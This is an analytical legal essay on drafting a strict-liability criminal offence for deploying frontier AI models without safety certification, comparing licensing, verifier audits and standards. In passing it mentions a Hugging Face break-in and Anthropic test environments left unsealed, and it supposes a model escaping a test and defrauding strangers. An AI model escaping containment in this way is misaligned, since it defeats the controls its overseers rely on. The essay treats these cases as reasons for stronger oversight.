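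A risk-based test lets the law act before a disaster occurs. New York's original ban on deployment used such a test, but the bill did not define an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, leaving the definition to later regulation or litigation, as JD Supra observed. The text Hochul signed also required developers to put safeguards in place before deployment. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, called such duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

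Hochul and the legislators dropped both the ban and the test based on computing costs when they negotiated the amendments, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Under the amended act, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what every frontier developer must include, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer could truthfully provide all of this information about a very dangerous model.

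The phrase "unreasonable risk" may be too vague for criminal law, but it also fits poorly with strict liability. If the jury judges the risk by what the developer could have known, the prosecution has to prove negligence, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. If the jury judges the risk by what later came to light, it can convict a company that did everything possible to find the danger.

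The offence can avoid this problem by prohibiting deployment unless the developer has met a stated condition. The Risk Evaluation Act, for example, requires a developer to disclose its data, weights and architecture to a federal testing programme before deployment. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, supports this requirement. In a criminal version, a prosecutor would need to prove that the company deployed the model and had not made the disclosure. The company would know both facts before it acted.

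### Does only a stated condition work?

The condition for a crime without fault may concern the model itself, rather than the developer's procedures, if the accused can perform the same check as the court. Food law works this way. John Park was charged because food in Acme's warehouse was exposed to rodents, and Acme could have sent its own inspector to look for the same things as the government's. A statute could, for example, prohibit the deployment of a model that scores above a fixed level on a specified test of help with biological weapons. The test would have to give much the same result each time, which is harder to achieve with a language model than with a warehouse inspection.

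The early version of the RAISE Act shows how easily vague words return. It required large developers to do five things before deployment. Four were fairly easy to check: adopt a written safety protocol, keep an unredacted copy, publish a redacted one, and record test results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the tests. The fifth was to implement "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk, which brings back the question of negligence. The bill also required protocols to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. The drafter of a crime could usefully apply the same rule to the statute.

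A stated condition can also be trivial. If Congress attached criminal penalties to New York's transparency report requirement, a company could commit a crime by leaving a supported language out of its report, but could release a dangerous model without committing this offence if its report was complete. The condition therefore has to make a disaster less likely, as an independent audit or a test of dangerous capabilities would. Even then, the misdemeanour would not apply to a company that passed every required test and released a model with a danger the tests missed. The law would have to leave that case to civil liability or a crime that requires fault.

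### Saying that no mental state is required

Leaving words such as "knowingly" out of the statute would not be enough to create strict liability, because judges usually read a mental state requirement into criminal laws that don't mention one. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court interpreted a federal gun law of this kind to require proof that the defendant knew his rifle could fire automatically, partly because the crime carried up to ten years in prison. A court might treat an AI misdemeanour as a public welfare offence, which would not require proof of fault, but it might also decide that software used for everyday tasks such as writing emails is too ordinary a product for that category.

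After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three earlier intrusions, which it traced to environments that were not sealed because of "a misunderstanding", according to Slabe. If a statute prohibited such tests outside a sealed environment, a company whose staff believed the environment was sealed would be guilty under strict liability but innocent if a court read in a requirement of knowledge.

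A drafter could adapt wording from Tsalidis's civil bill, which imposes liability "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent" and bars the developer from arguing in its defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. In a criminal statute, this language should apply to the safety condition. The statute could still require prosecutors to show that someone at the company knew it was making the model available. That would be easy to prove after a product launch, and the requirement would protect a company that exposed a model through a server error. Express wording would make Congress's intent clear, but it would not settle how severe a penalty the Constitution allows.

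### Slabe's alternative and the due-diligence defence

Slabe would convict a company that developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a statutory threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. He bases this offence on section 199 of the United Kingdom's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if an associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable fraud prevention procedures. Slabe's offence would put the burden of proving that it took care on the company, which has most of the evidence.

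Slabe rejects a simpler reform proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis. American law already makes a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, and Diamantis would extend this rule to AI systems that the company controls. Slabe objects that an AI has no guilty mind to attribute to the company, and that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt under this rule, whereas in his own version the trial would be about those safeguards.

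Slabe argues against making the offence strict. The Supreme Court has mostly confined strict criminal liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the public condemnation that he wants a conviction to carry. Strict liability would also deter useful work, because AI has a far wider range of benefits than transporting nuclear waste. He adds that such a law would be politically difficult to pass.

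These are good reasons not to base a strict-liability crime on harm. They apply much less to a misdemeanour based on a condition that the developer can check, since that would mainly deter companies from skipping the check. Slabe accepts that liability need not depend on anyone's state of mind if a lab "ships without a required audit", although he is discussing regulatory law there and treats criminal law separately. The offence he proposes would not cover a reckless release that caused no harm. He cites an American precedent for punishing a company's failure to comply, the crime behind TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024, but that crime requires a wilful failure to maintain a programme against money laundering.

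The case for a due-diligence defence therefore depends on what "unsafe" means. If guilt depends on harm or unreasonable risk, the statute needs the defence, because otherwise even a careful company cannot be sure it is obeying the law. If guilt depends on whether the company completed an audit, a general defence would do more damage than good. The company could turn a simple trial into a long argument about its compliance department, and prosecutors would lose most of the advantage of strict liability.

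The offence would still need to protect careful developers that release a model after an approved laboratory wrongly certifies that it passed. A narrow defence, modelled on the guaranty clause in food law, could spare a developer the penalty if it relied in good faith on a signed certificate from an approved tester. The defence would end when the developer learned of the error.

*AI Model Safety* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham filed in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, provides that a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Publishing these documents would thus protect a company that was merely negligent, whereas a good-faith exception to the misdemeanour would cover only a mistake about the condition itself.

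### Who could be charged

An early version of the RAISE Act defines a "person" to include individuals as well as companies, but its deployment ban applies only to a "large developer", meaning a person that has trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing. A chief executive who approves a release has not personally trained a model, so the ban may not cover them. To cover executives clearly, a criminal statute should apply to any person who deploys the model or causes its deployment, as food law does by also prohibiting "causing" a banned act.

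A definition can also cover employees who are too junior. In the copy of the Risk Evaluation Act on Congress.wiki, "developer" covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system. Read literally in a criminal case, "codes" would include a junior programmer with no say over the release. Tsalidis's bill has a better test. It covers people who control a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models, and excludes passive investors and individual board members without that authority. This is close to the test in Park, which based liability on an officer's power to prevent or correct the violation.

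An early version of the RAISE Act would also have made each company designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. That would give prosecutors an obvious person to investigate, but the criminal statute should not limit liability to the designated officer. Otherwise a company could designate someone with no power to stop a launch, and a chief executive who overruled them would escape liability.

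Companies that only host another firm's model are a harder case. Slabe's offence requires the defendant to have both developed and deployed the system, so it would not reach a business that downloaded published weights and sold access to them. Tsalidis also exempts independent hosts, because they have limited ability to test or safeguard the models. That exemption is fair if the host does not change the model, but a host that removes the safeguards creates a new danger. A misdemeanour could cover such a host by treating a substantial modification as a new deployment.

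### What counts as one offence

Congress would also have to choose the unit of prosecution, which could be a model, a release, a day or a user. Suppose a company makes an unaudited model available to ten million people for 90 days. That would be one offence if counted by model or release, 90 if counted by day, and ten million if counted by user. When a statute leaves the unit unclear, the Supreme Court resolves the doubt against multiple punishments, so if Congress didn't specify a unit, the company would probably face a single count.

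Charging one count per user would make the maximum penalty absurdly high, while charging one count per model would mean that a company faced no further penalty for continuing to break the law. Food law falls between these extremes. Section 331 prohibits introducing a bad product into commerce, so each shipment can be a separate count. The nearest equivalent for AI is each release of a new or substantially modified version, which also requires a new report in New York. But the amended RAISE Act lets developers define in their own frameworks when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. A criminal statute should set that threshold itself, so that a developer's own criteria don't affect how many counts it faces.

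Legisletter notes that the Risk Evaluation Act's fine accrues daily. If each day also counted as a separate misdemeanour with a possible jail term, a judge could order consecutive terms that add up to far more than one year. Daily counts do, however, give a company a reason to withdraw a model quickly. A drafter could keep that incentive by treating the release as one offence for which an individual can go to jail, and adding a daily fine for as long as the company keeps the model available.

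The daily fine makes sense for a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can switch off. If the developer publishes the weights, other people will have copied them by the time a prosecutor acts, and it cannot recall those copies. The statute should therefore count publication as a single offence and stop any daily fine once the developer has taken down the files it controls.

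## Should guilt turn on a missing licence or a breached standard?

A legislature can make it a crime to deploy a model without an authority's approval (a licence-based condition) or when the model or its developer fails a stated safety requirement (a standards-based condition). Prosecutors can easily prove that a licence is missing, but an authority then has to review every application before release. Under a standards-based condition, companies don't have to wait for approval, but a jury has to decide whether they met the standard. For a crime that needs no proof of fault, the best design combines the two by punishing deployment without a current certificate from a government-licensed tester and leaving most breaches of the underlying standards to civil penalties.

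### Drug law punishes both

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains both kinds of offence, and each carries the strict-liability misdemeanour penalty. Section 355 of title 21 prohibits shipping a "new drug" across state lines without an FDA approval in effect. Under section 351, a drug counts as adulterated, and so is illegal to ship, if the maker's methods, facilities or controls do not conform to "current good manufacturing practice".

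To convict someone of selling an unapproved drug, prosecutors must show that he shipped the product or caused its shipment, that it was a new drug, and that no approval was in effect. If they prove all three, he is guilty even if the drug works. They can prove the lack of approval from the FDA's records. Most of the argument is about whether the drug was "new", because the Act doesn't count a drug as new if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe and effective for its labelled use. The Supreme Court made this exemption very narrow in 1973, when it held that such recognition must rest on the kind of evidence required for approval.

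A manufacturing case takes more work. Inspectors collect batch records and compare them with FDA regulations, which require, for example, written procedures and a quality control unit with authority to reject a batch. Prosecutors don't have to find a defective pill. But when the regulations don't answer a question, experts for each side dispute it at trial. In a civil case against Barr Laboratories in 1993, a federal judge in New Jersey had to decide when a manufacturer may retest a failed batch, and he agreed partly with the company and partly with the FDA.

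The manufacturing charge is worth this trouble because it covers a company that has its approval and then becomes careless.

### Licensing laws that require more fault

Under other licensing laws, a missing licence alone is not enough for a conviction. The US Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to possess or use a nuclear reactor without a licence, but a violation is a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, only if it is wilful. This usually means that the defendant knew he was breaking the law. The requirement adds little difficulty for prosecutors, since anyone running a reactor knows about the regulator, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness.

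The United Kingdom's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 combines a licensing offence with a due diligence defence. Section 19 forbids anyone to carry on regulated financial business, such as taking deposits, without authorisation or an exemption, and section 23 makes doing so a crime with a maximum sentence of two years. Prosecutors need not prove that the accused knew he needed authorisation, but a court must acquit him if he shows that he took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. The defence can help a firm that took careful legal advice on the often difficult question of whether its business was regulated. An authorised firm that exceeds its permission generally commits no crime under section 20, and the regulator deals with it instead.

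The maximum sentence therefore rises with the protection for the accused: one year in American drug law, two in British financial law and ten in American nuclear law. For AI, the British defence would matter most where the boundary of the licensing rule is unclear. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations can easily tell that a 10^26 threshold applies, but it might need a lawyer to decide whether a fine-tuned version counts as a new model.

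### Licences for AI models

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in tests and hand over material on request. The results would go to the developer as feedback and to the Department of Energy as evidence for designing permanent rules. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the bill as barring deployment until a system meets the programme's safety criteria, but a company could receive alarming results and still deploy lawfully. Congress would have to add a pass mark to turn the bill into a licensing law. The superintelligence bill would create a licence, since developers would need final federal approval before each public release.

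The executive branch has so far refused to require licences. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in the section creating this framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. An agency therefore could not base a crime on that section, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

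The length of the review was already disputed in that voluntary scheme. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Developers update model weights almost weekly, according to Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so even 30 days is long. If every update needed a 30-day review, a company would have about four newer versions waiting by the time the first was approved.

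A licensing agency would find money more easily than staff. Drug companies pay the FDA more than $4 million for each major application, and a frontier developer could easily afford a similar fee. But the agency would have to compete with those developers for people who can test the most capable models. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a classified benchmark. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approvals, where the government publishes its criteria and courts and journalists can eventually examine the record. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face review.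 A crime of deploying without a licence would need at least a published screen of this kind, or a written notice to each developer.

Licensing also gives officials power over companies they dislike. Anthropic is one company with reason to worry. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes it as "targeted by a capricious executive branch". Companies could abuse the system too. A developer might submit a model with all its safeguards running and then remove some for favoured customers, so an approval would have to name the configuration that the agency tested.

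### Standards written by the developer or the government

The quickest way to create a standards-based crime would be to make it an offence for a developer to break its own published safety framework, which California's SB 53 already punishes with civil penalties. Prosecutors would compare what the company promised with what it did. No agency would have to write technical rules, and the company could hardly claim not to know commitments it had written itself.

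If breaching their own safety frameworks were a crime, companies would respond by promising less. Suppose one developer promises to rerun its biological-weapons tests after every update and to halt a release if the model passes a stated danger level, while another promises to "consider relevant test results". If both release an update without testing it, only the first has committed a crime, and it would weaken its framework before the next release. A civil penalty of up to $1 million gives companies some reason to do this, but a possible jail term for the chief executive would give them a much stronger one. California requires a developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of materially changing its framework, which might embarrass a company that weakens its promises but does not stop it.

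A legislature could reduce the problem by specifying the framework's minimum contents, such as which tests to run and how often. The more it specifies, though, the more the framework becomes a government standard, and such standards would arrive slowly. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year after enactment to write standards for deploying AI agents securely, including tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Most organisations could ignore them, though the bill would push federal contractors to comply. A criminal law that refers to standards NIST or another body later revises would raise separate questions about notice and delegation.

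As in a drug manufacturing case, a prosecutor could readily show that a company kept no logs, but would need experts to show that its evaluation of an agent's security was inadequate. Industry custom would be a poor substitute for a written rule. As *Catastrophic Liability* recounts, an American court in 1932 held a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugs had one. Negligence law can hold a whole industry to a higher standard after an accident, but a criminal law without a fault element should not, because the tug's owner had no means of knowing beforehand that a radio was compulsory.

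### Independent audits

The main AI safety bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have private auditors assess developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations". Each very large developer would have to retain one to continually assess whether its framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Violating the bill's reporting duties would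 carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Congress could add a crime to this scheme for a company that has no licensed verifier, or for one whose safeguards fall below "acceptable levels". The first would be simple to prove, but the second would mean another contest between experts. If the law instead required a certificate, the verifier would settle the technical question before deployment, and the prosecutor would only have to prove that the company deployed a covered model without a current certificate. The bill's design also suits products that change weekly, since the verifier assesses the company continuously instead of clearing each model.

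The scheme then depends on the verifiers' honesty. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, expects each verifier to build a track record, which would give it an incentive to do good work. It adds that no developer wants a verifier that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a strict verifier may also be slow and expensive, so the same market could reward leniency. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that pollution auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, the reports became more truthful and the factories polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an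 AI model, so lenient AI audits would be even harder to detect. A criminal statute that relies on certificates should therefore not let developers choose their verifiers.

The government would also need ways to discipline verifiers. An earlier draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill required audits twice a year but gave verifiers a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. If Congress keeps such a shield, it should let the Commerce Department revoke the licence of a verifier that approves companies carelessly, and require those companies to get new certificates from another verifier. The audits themselves have met resistance, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime".

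Ball's proposal relies on a reward rather than a penalty like the FRONTIER Act's. Developers could join a private body, authorised and overseen by the government, that would certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, they could not be sued for damages when customers misuse their models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Because joining would be voluntary, going without a certificate could not itself be a crime. Congress could, however, combine the scheme with licensing by requiring government approval only from developers that lack a private certificate. This would spare the agency much of its workload and give developers a strong reason to join.

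### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated its own draft in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that a company spokesperson told Politico the draft sets out policies Anthropic had been advocating since June. The draft also relies on independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects the evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Gujarat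 experiment supports his prediction, since the auditors there were also working for the companies they inspected.

Under this draft, developers would not need approval to release a model. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of the kind of catastrophe California's SB 53 addresses, with the same casualty and damage thresholds. Hashim adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of a blocking order to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

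It would be hard to build a deployment offence on this draft, because it neither requires companies to get approval nor sets a standard that models must meet. The obvious crime would be disobeying the court's order, which federal courts can already punish as contempt. That crime would be very easy to prove and fair to the accused, but it would come too late for a model whose weights the developer had already published. The FRONTIER Act would allow earlier action because, according to BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could order the emergency suspension of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking such an order would make a good second misdemeanour alongside deployment without a certificate.

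Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's language on overriding state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough". Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

### The White House order and accord of 29 September

President Trump signed two documents about AI on 29 September 2026, and neither creates a duty that a prosecutor could enforce. One is an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence". The new term is "Super Intelligence" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A criminal statute should avoid the term, because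 the superintelligence bill uses almost the same word for the systems it would ban.

The other document is an accord signed by the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord says codifying the steps may eventually make sense. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote experts who doubt that self-policing will work and criticise the accord's vague language.

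If Congress codified the accord, some of the four layers would suit a strict-liability crime much better than others. A prosecutor could prove from company records that no external auditor had examined the controls, or that the board had no independent committee. The accord's commitment that models should not hack systems in unintended ways would be unsuitable, because a company could break it even if it did everything else it had promised.

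### The options compared

| Guilt depends on | Main issue at trial | Speed | Cost and capacity | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing government approval | Whether the law covers the model | Slow, with a review before release | Agency needs its own expert testers | Submit one configuration and sell another |
| Breaking the developer's own framework | What the company promised | No queue | Cheap for government | Promise little |
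| Breaking a government standard | Whether the company's practice met it | No queue, but standards take a year or more to write | Agency writes rules and inspects | Produce good paperwork for poor tests |
| Missing certificate from a licensed verifier | Whether a valid certificate was in force | Assessment runs alongside development | Developers pay; agency supervises verifiers | Choose a lenient verifier |
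| Disobeying an order to stop | Whether the company received and ignored it | Starts only once officials act | Agency must build a case for each model | Release before the order arrives |

A missing certificate is the best trigger for the misdemeanour, provided that developers cannot choose their own verifiers. Trials would be as simple as in a licensing case, but one agency would not have to test everything. Verifiers would still apply the standards, and regulators could enforce them with civil penalties.

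### When does a modified model need fresh approval?

If a law requires prior approval, companies need to know which changes to a model require a new one. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model doesn't settle this. The bill text from Representative Lori Trahan's office adds the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "substantial modification" to the total for the original training run. That total is used to decide whether the law covers a model, not whether an approved model has changed enough to need a new approval.

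Drug law sorts manufacturing changes by their likely effect. A company needs FDA approval before selling a drug made with a major change. It must tell the agency about moderate changes, and can make some of them at once and others after 30 days. It reports minor changes annually. For medical devices, Congress went further in December 2022 by letting the FDA approve a plan for future changes, so that a maker that stays within the plan can update its product without a new application. The FDA developed this idea largely with AI-based devices in mind.

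A similar plan would suit frontier models. The verifier would approve a range of updates and a set of tests, and the developer would run the tests before releasing each update. The developer would need a new certificate if the results fell outside the approved range, or if the update removed a safeguard or gave the model a substantial new power, such as control of other companies' computers. The amount of extra training would not be a reliable trigger by itself. "Reasoning" models owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run, and Ball points out that thresholds designed before they arrived would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier.

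Urgent repairs need an exception. A drug maker can strengthen a warning label immediately if it notifies the FDA. An AI developer should likewise be able to block a newly discovered misuse at once and complete the tests afterwards. Otherwise the law would force it to keep a model with a known danger on the market until the tests were done.

### Does approval protect the developer?

Approval should protect a company from the deployment misdemeanour, because the crime is deploying without approval. It is harder to say whether approval should protect the company from other charges. Drug approval gives no immunity from the manufacturing rules. Under the Clean Water Act, by contrast, a factory that complies with its discharge permit generally counts as complying with the Act. Congress made an exception for standards on toxic pollutants that injure human health, so a permit doesn't protect a factory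 from a stricter new standard on those pollutants. A federal appeals court held in 2001 that a permit protects a factory only for discharges that the factory disclosed to the authority and that the authority could reasonably have anticipated.

An AI statute should copy both limits. If a developer's internal tests show that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and the developer omits those results from its application, its certificate should be no defence. The protection should also end if the developer learns of a grave new danger and doesn't report it within a short period, such as the 72 hours that Anthropic's draft allows evaluators. Without such a rule, a company with a certificate would have a reason to stop looking for problems. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal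 compliance because of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a felony, and Congress should extend that rule to statements made to licensed verifiers. Honest companies have some protection even if the statute includes no defence for them. In a 1973 water pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a company could defend itself by showing that the government's regulations had misled it about what the law required. A private verifier's mistake might not count as the government's, so the statute would still need the narrow good-faith defence for companies that rely on a wrong certificate.

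Ball's safe harbour, by contrast, concerns lawsuits over customers' misuse, not prosecution. He accepts that OpenAI could, and likely should, face civil liability if a model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. The safe harbour would therefore do little for a company in a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Can the accused attack a wrongful refusal?

If an agency refused approval for a bad reason and the developer deployed anyway, the developer would want to tell the jury about the bad reason. American courts have generally required people to challenge the refusal before going ahead. In *Poulos v. New Hampshire* (1953), a Jehovah's Witness held a religious meeting in a city park after the council refused him a licence. The state courts found the refusal arbitrary but upheld his $20 fine, because he could have asked a court to order the council to issue the licence. The US Supreme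 Court affirmed the conviction.

In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to regulations. The defendants had sold beef above a wartime price ceiling and wanted to argue at trial that the ceiling was unlawful. Congress had required such challenges to go first to the price administrator and then to a special court, and had barred other courts from considering them. The defendants had not used this procedure, and the Court upheld their convictions. Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress could not let a court convict people while forbidding it to consider whether the rule they broke was valid. The argument for barring a late challenge is stronger in a licensing case, because a refused applicant knows about the decision, whereas a butcher might not have read the price regulations in time.

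This approach has limits. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), prosecutors charged a demolition company with breaking an asbestos rule under the Clean Air Act. The Act allowed only one appeals court to review an "emission standard" and set a 30-day deadline for challenges. The Supreme Court still let the company argue that the rule was not an emission standard, and the company won because the rule told workers how to handle asbestos and set no limit on emissions. An AI developer could similarly argue at trial that the licensing law did not cover its model, whatever the agency had decided. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a case about deportation orders, the Court added that if an administrative decision plays a critical part in a criminal conviction, the accused must have had some meaningful chance of judicial review of that decision.

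A drafter who wants to bar late challenges must also say so expressly. In the 2025 civil case *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, the Supreme Court held that a defendant can normally dispute an agency's interpretation of a statute in enforcement proceedings unless Congress has provided otherwise.

The AI statute should therefore bar a developer from challenging a licence refusal at its criminal trial, but only if it could have obtained a quick court decision beforehand. Congress could give the agency 30 days to rule on an application and send appeals directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which would have perhaps another 60 days to decide. Developers also need a remedy if the agency never rules, because they would have no decision to appeal in the ordinary way. The court could order the agency to rule by a fixed date, which is safer than treating silence as approval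 because the application may concern a model that nobody has tested.

Private verifiers need slightly different rules. A developer that one verifier has refused should be able to ask the Commerce Department for a second assessment, with the first report attached, and then go to court if the department also refuses. The developer should not be allowed to try other verifiers until one approves. It also should not be allowed to deploy while its appeal is pending, because nobody can recall the weights if the court upholds the refusal.

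## Can a crime be tied to safety standards that keep changing?

A crime can depend on standards that change if Congress itself defines the forbidden act and companies can find out in advance which version applies to them. American courts have often upheld convictions for breaking rules that an agency wrote years after Congress passed the statute. They are less tolerant of wording too vague for people to tell what it forbids, especially when the crime requires no guilty state of mind. A drafter also has to be careful with private standards bodies, because the Constitution limits the power Congress can give them.

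### Fair notice and vague words

A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that they can enforce it as they like. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago ordinance that made it an offence to disobey a police order to move on. Officers gave the order to groups that included a suspected gang member and were standing around "with no apparent purpose", and each officer decided what counted as an apparent purpose.

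The Court applies the test more strictly to some laws than others. In the leading case, *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required businesses to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called The Flipside sued before the village could enforce the ordinance against it. An appeals court found the ordinance too vague, but the Supreme Court upheld it. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that economic regulation faces a looser test because businesses plan ahead, can be expected to read the relevant law, and can often ask the regulator what a rule means. Criminal laws face a stricter test than civil ones. Marshall also wrote that a requirement of knowledge "may mitigate a law's vagueness", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

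Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* calls these distinctions "blunt categorizations", and a strict-liability AI misdemeanour would fall on both sides of them. It would regulate business, and few businesses are better able to hire lawyers than frontier developers. But it would also be a crime with no mental-state requirement. If prosecutors have to prove that a shopkeeper knew his pipes were for smoking cannabis, he can hardly complain that the law took him by surprise. Without that requirement, the statute's wording alone has to warn people what is illegal. In *Morales*, Justice John Paul Stevens, in a passage that two other justices joined, similarly contrasted business rules that require knowledge with a criminal law that has no mental element.

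The Court has also struck down a criminal provision that combined strict liability with uncertain science. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), it rejected as too vague part of a Pennsylvania abortion law that threatened doctors with prosecution if they failed to take certain precautions when a fetus was viable or "may be viable". The Court has since abandoned the abortion right that the case protected, but the vagueness reasoning didn't depend on that right alone. Experts could disagree about whether a particular fetus was viable, and a doctor who made an honest mistake could still be guilty. An AI developer would be in much the same position if its guilt depended on whether experts later agreed that its model was dangerous.

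### "Unreasonable risk of critical harm"

New York's legislators used this phrase in the civil deployment ban that they later dropped from the RAISE Act. If Congress put it in a strict-liability crime, defence lawyers would challenge it, and two Supreme Court decisions suggest how they would argue.

The more helpful case for prosecutors is *United States v. National Dairy Products Corp* (1963). Federal law made it a crime to sell goods at "unreasonably low prices" in order to destroy competition. Prosecutors accused a large dairy company of selling milk below cost in the Kansas City area to drive out smaller rivals. The trial court dismissed these charges because it thought "unreasonably low prices" was too vague, but the Supreme Court reinstated them. It considered the statute only as it applied to the conduct charged, and any company could understand that the law forbade selling below cost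 with the specific intention of destroying competitors and for no legitimate commercial reason.

The word "unreasonably" therefore survived because the charge rested on a measurable fact, the cost of the milk, and because prosecutors had to prove a bad purpose. An AI offence worded like New York's ban would have neither, since the risk of a catastrophe has no equivalent of cost price and strict liability removes the need to prove purpose. Prosecutors could try to compensate by choosing an extreme case and describing it precisely in the indictment, but the Supreme Court warned in *National Dairy* that a "beadsight indictment" cannot correct a "blunderbuss statute".

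The other decision, *Johnson v. United States* (2015), concerned a law that imposed at least 15 years in prison on people who possessed a gun illegally after three convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted as violent any felony that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether that was dangerous enough. After four earlier attempts to explain the clause, the Court struck it down because it left unclear how to measure a crime's risk and how much risk was enough for a crime to count.

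Both problems would arise with AI. Suppose one evaluator estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model will help someone cause a billion-dollar disaster, and another estimates 1 in 100. The expected damage is $100,000 a year on the first estimate and $10 million on the second. There is no long record of such disasters to check either figure against. Even if the experts agreed on 1 in 100, one juror might acquit because the model's benefits were much larger than $10 million, while another might think that no company should run a 1% annual risk of a disaster.
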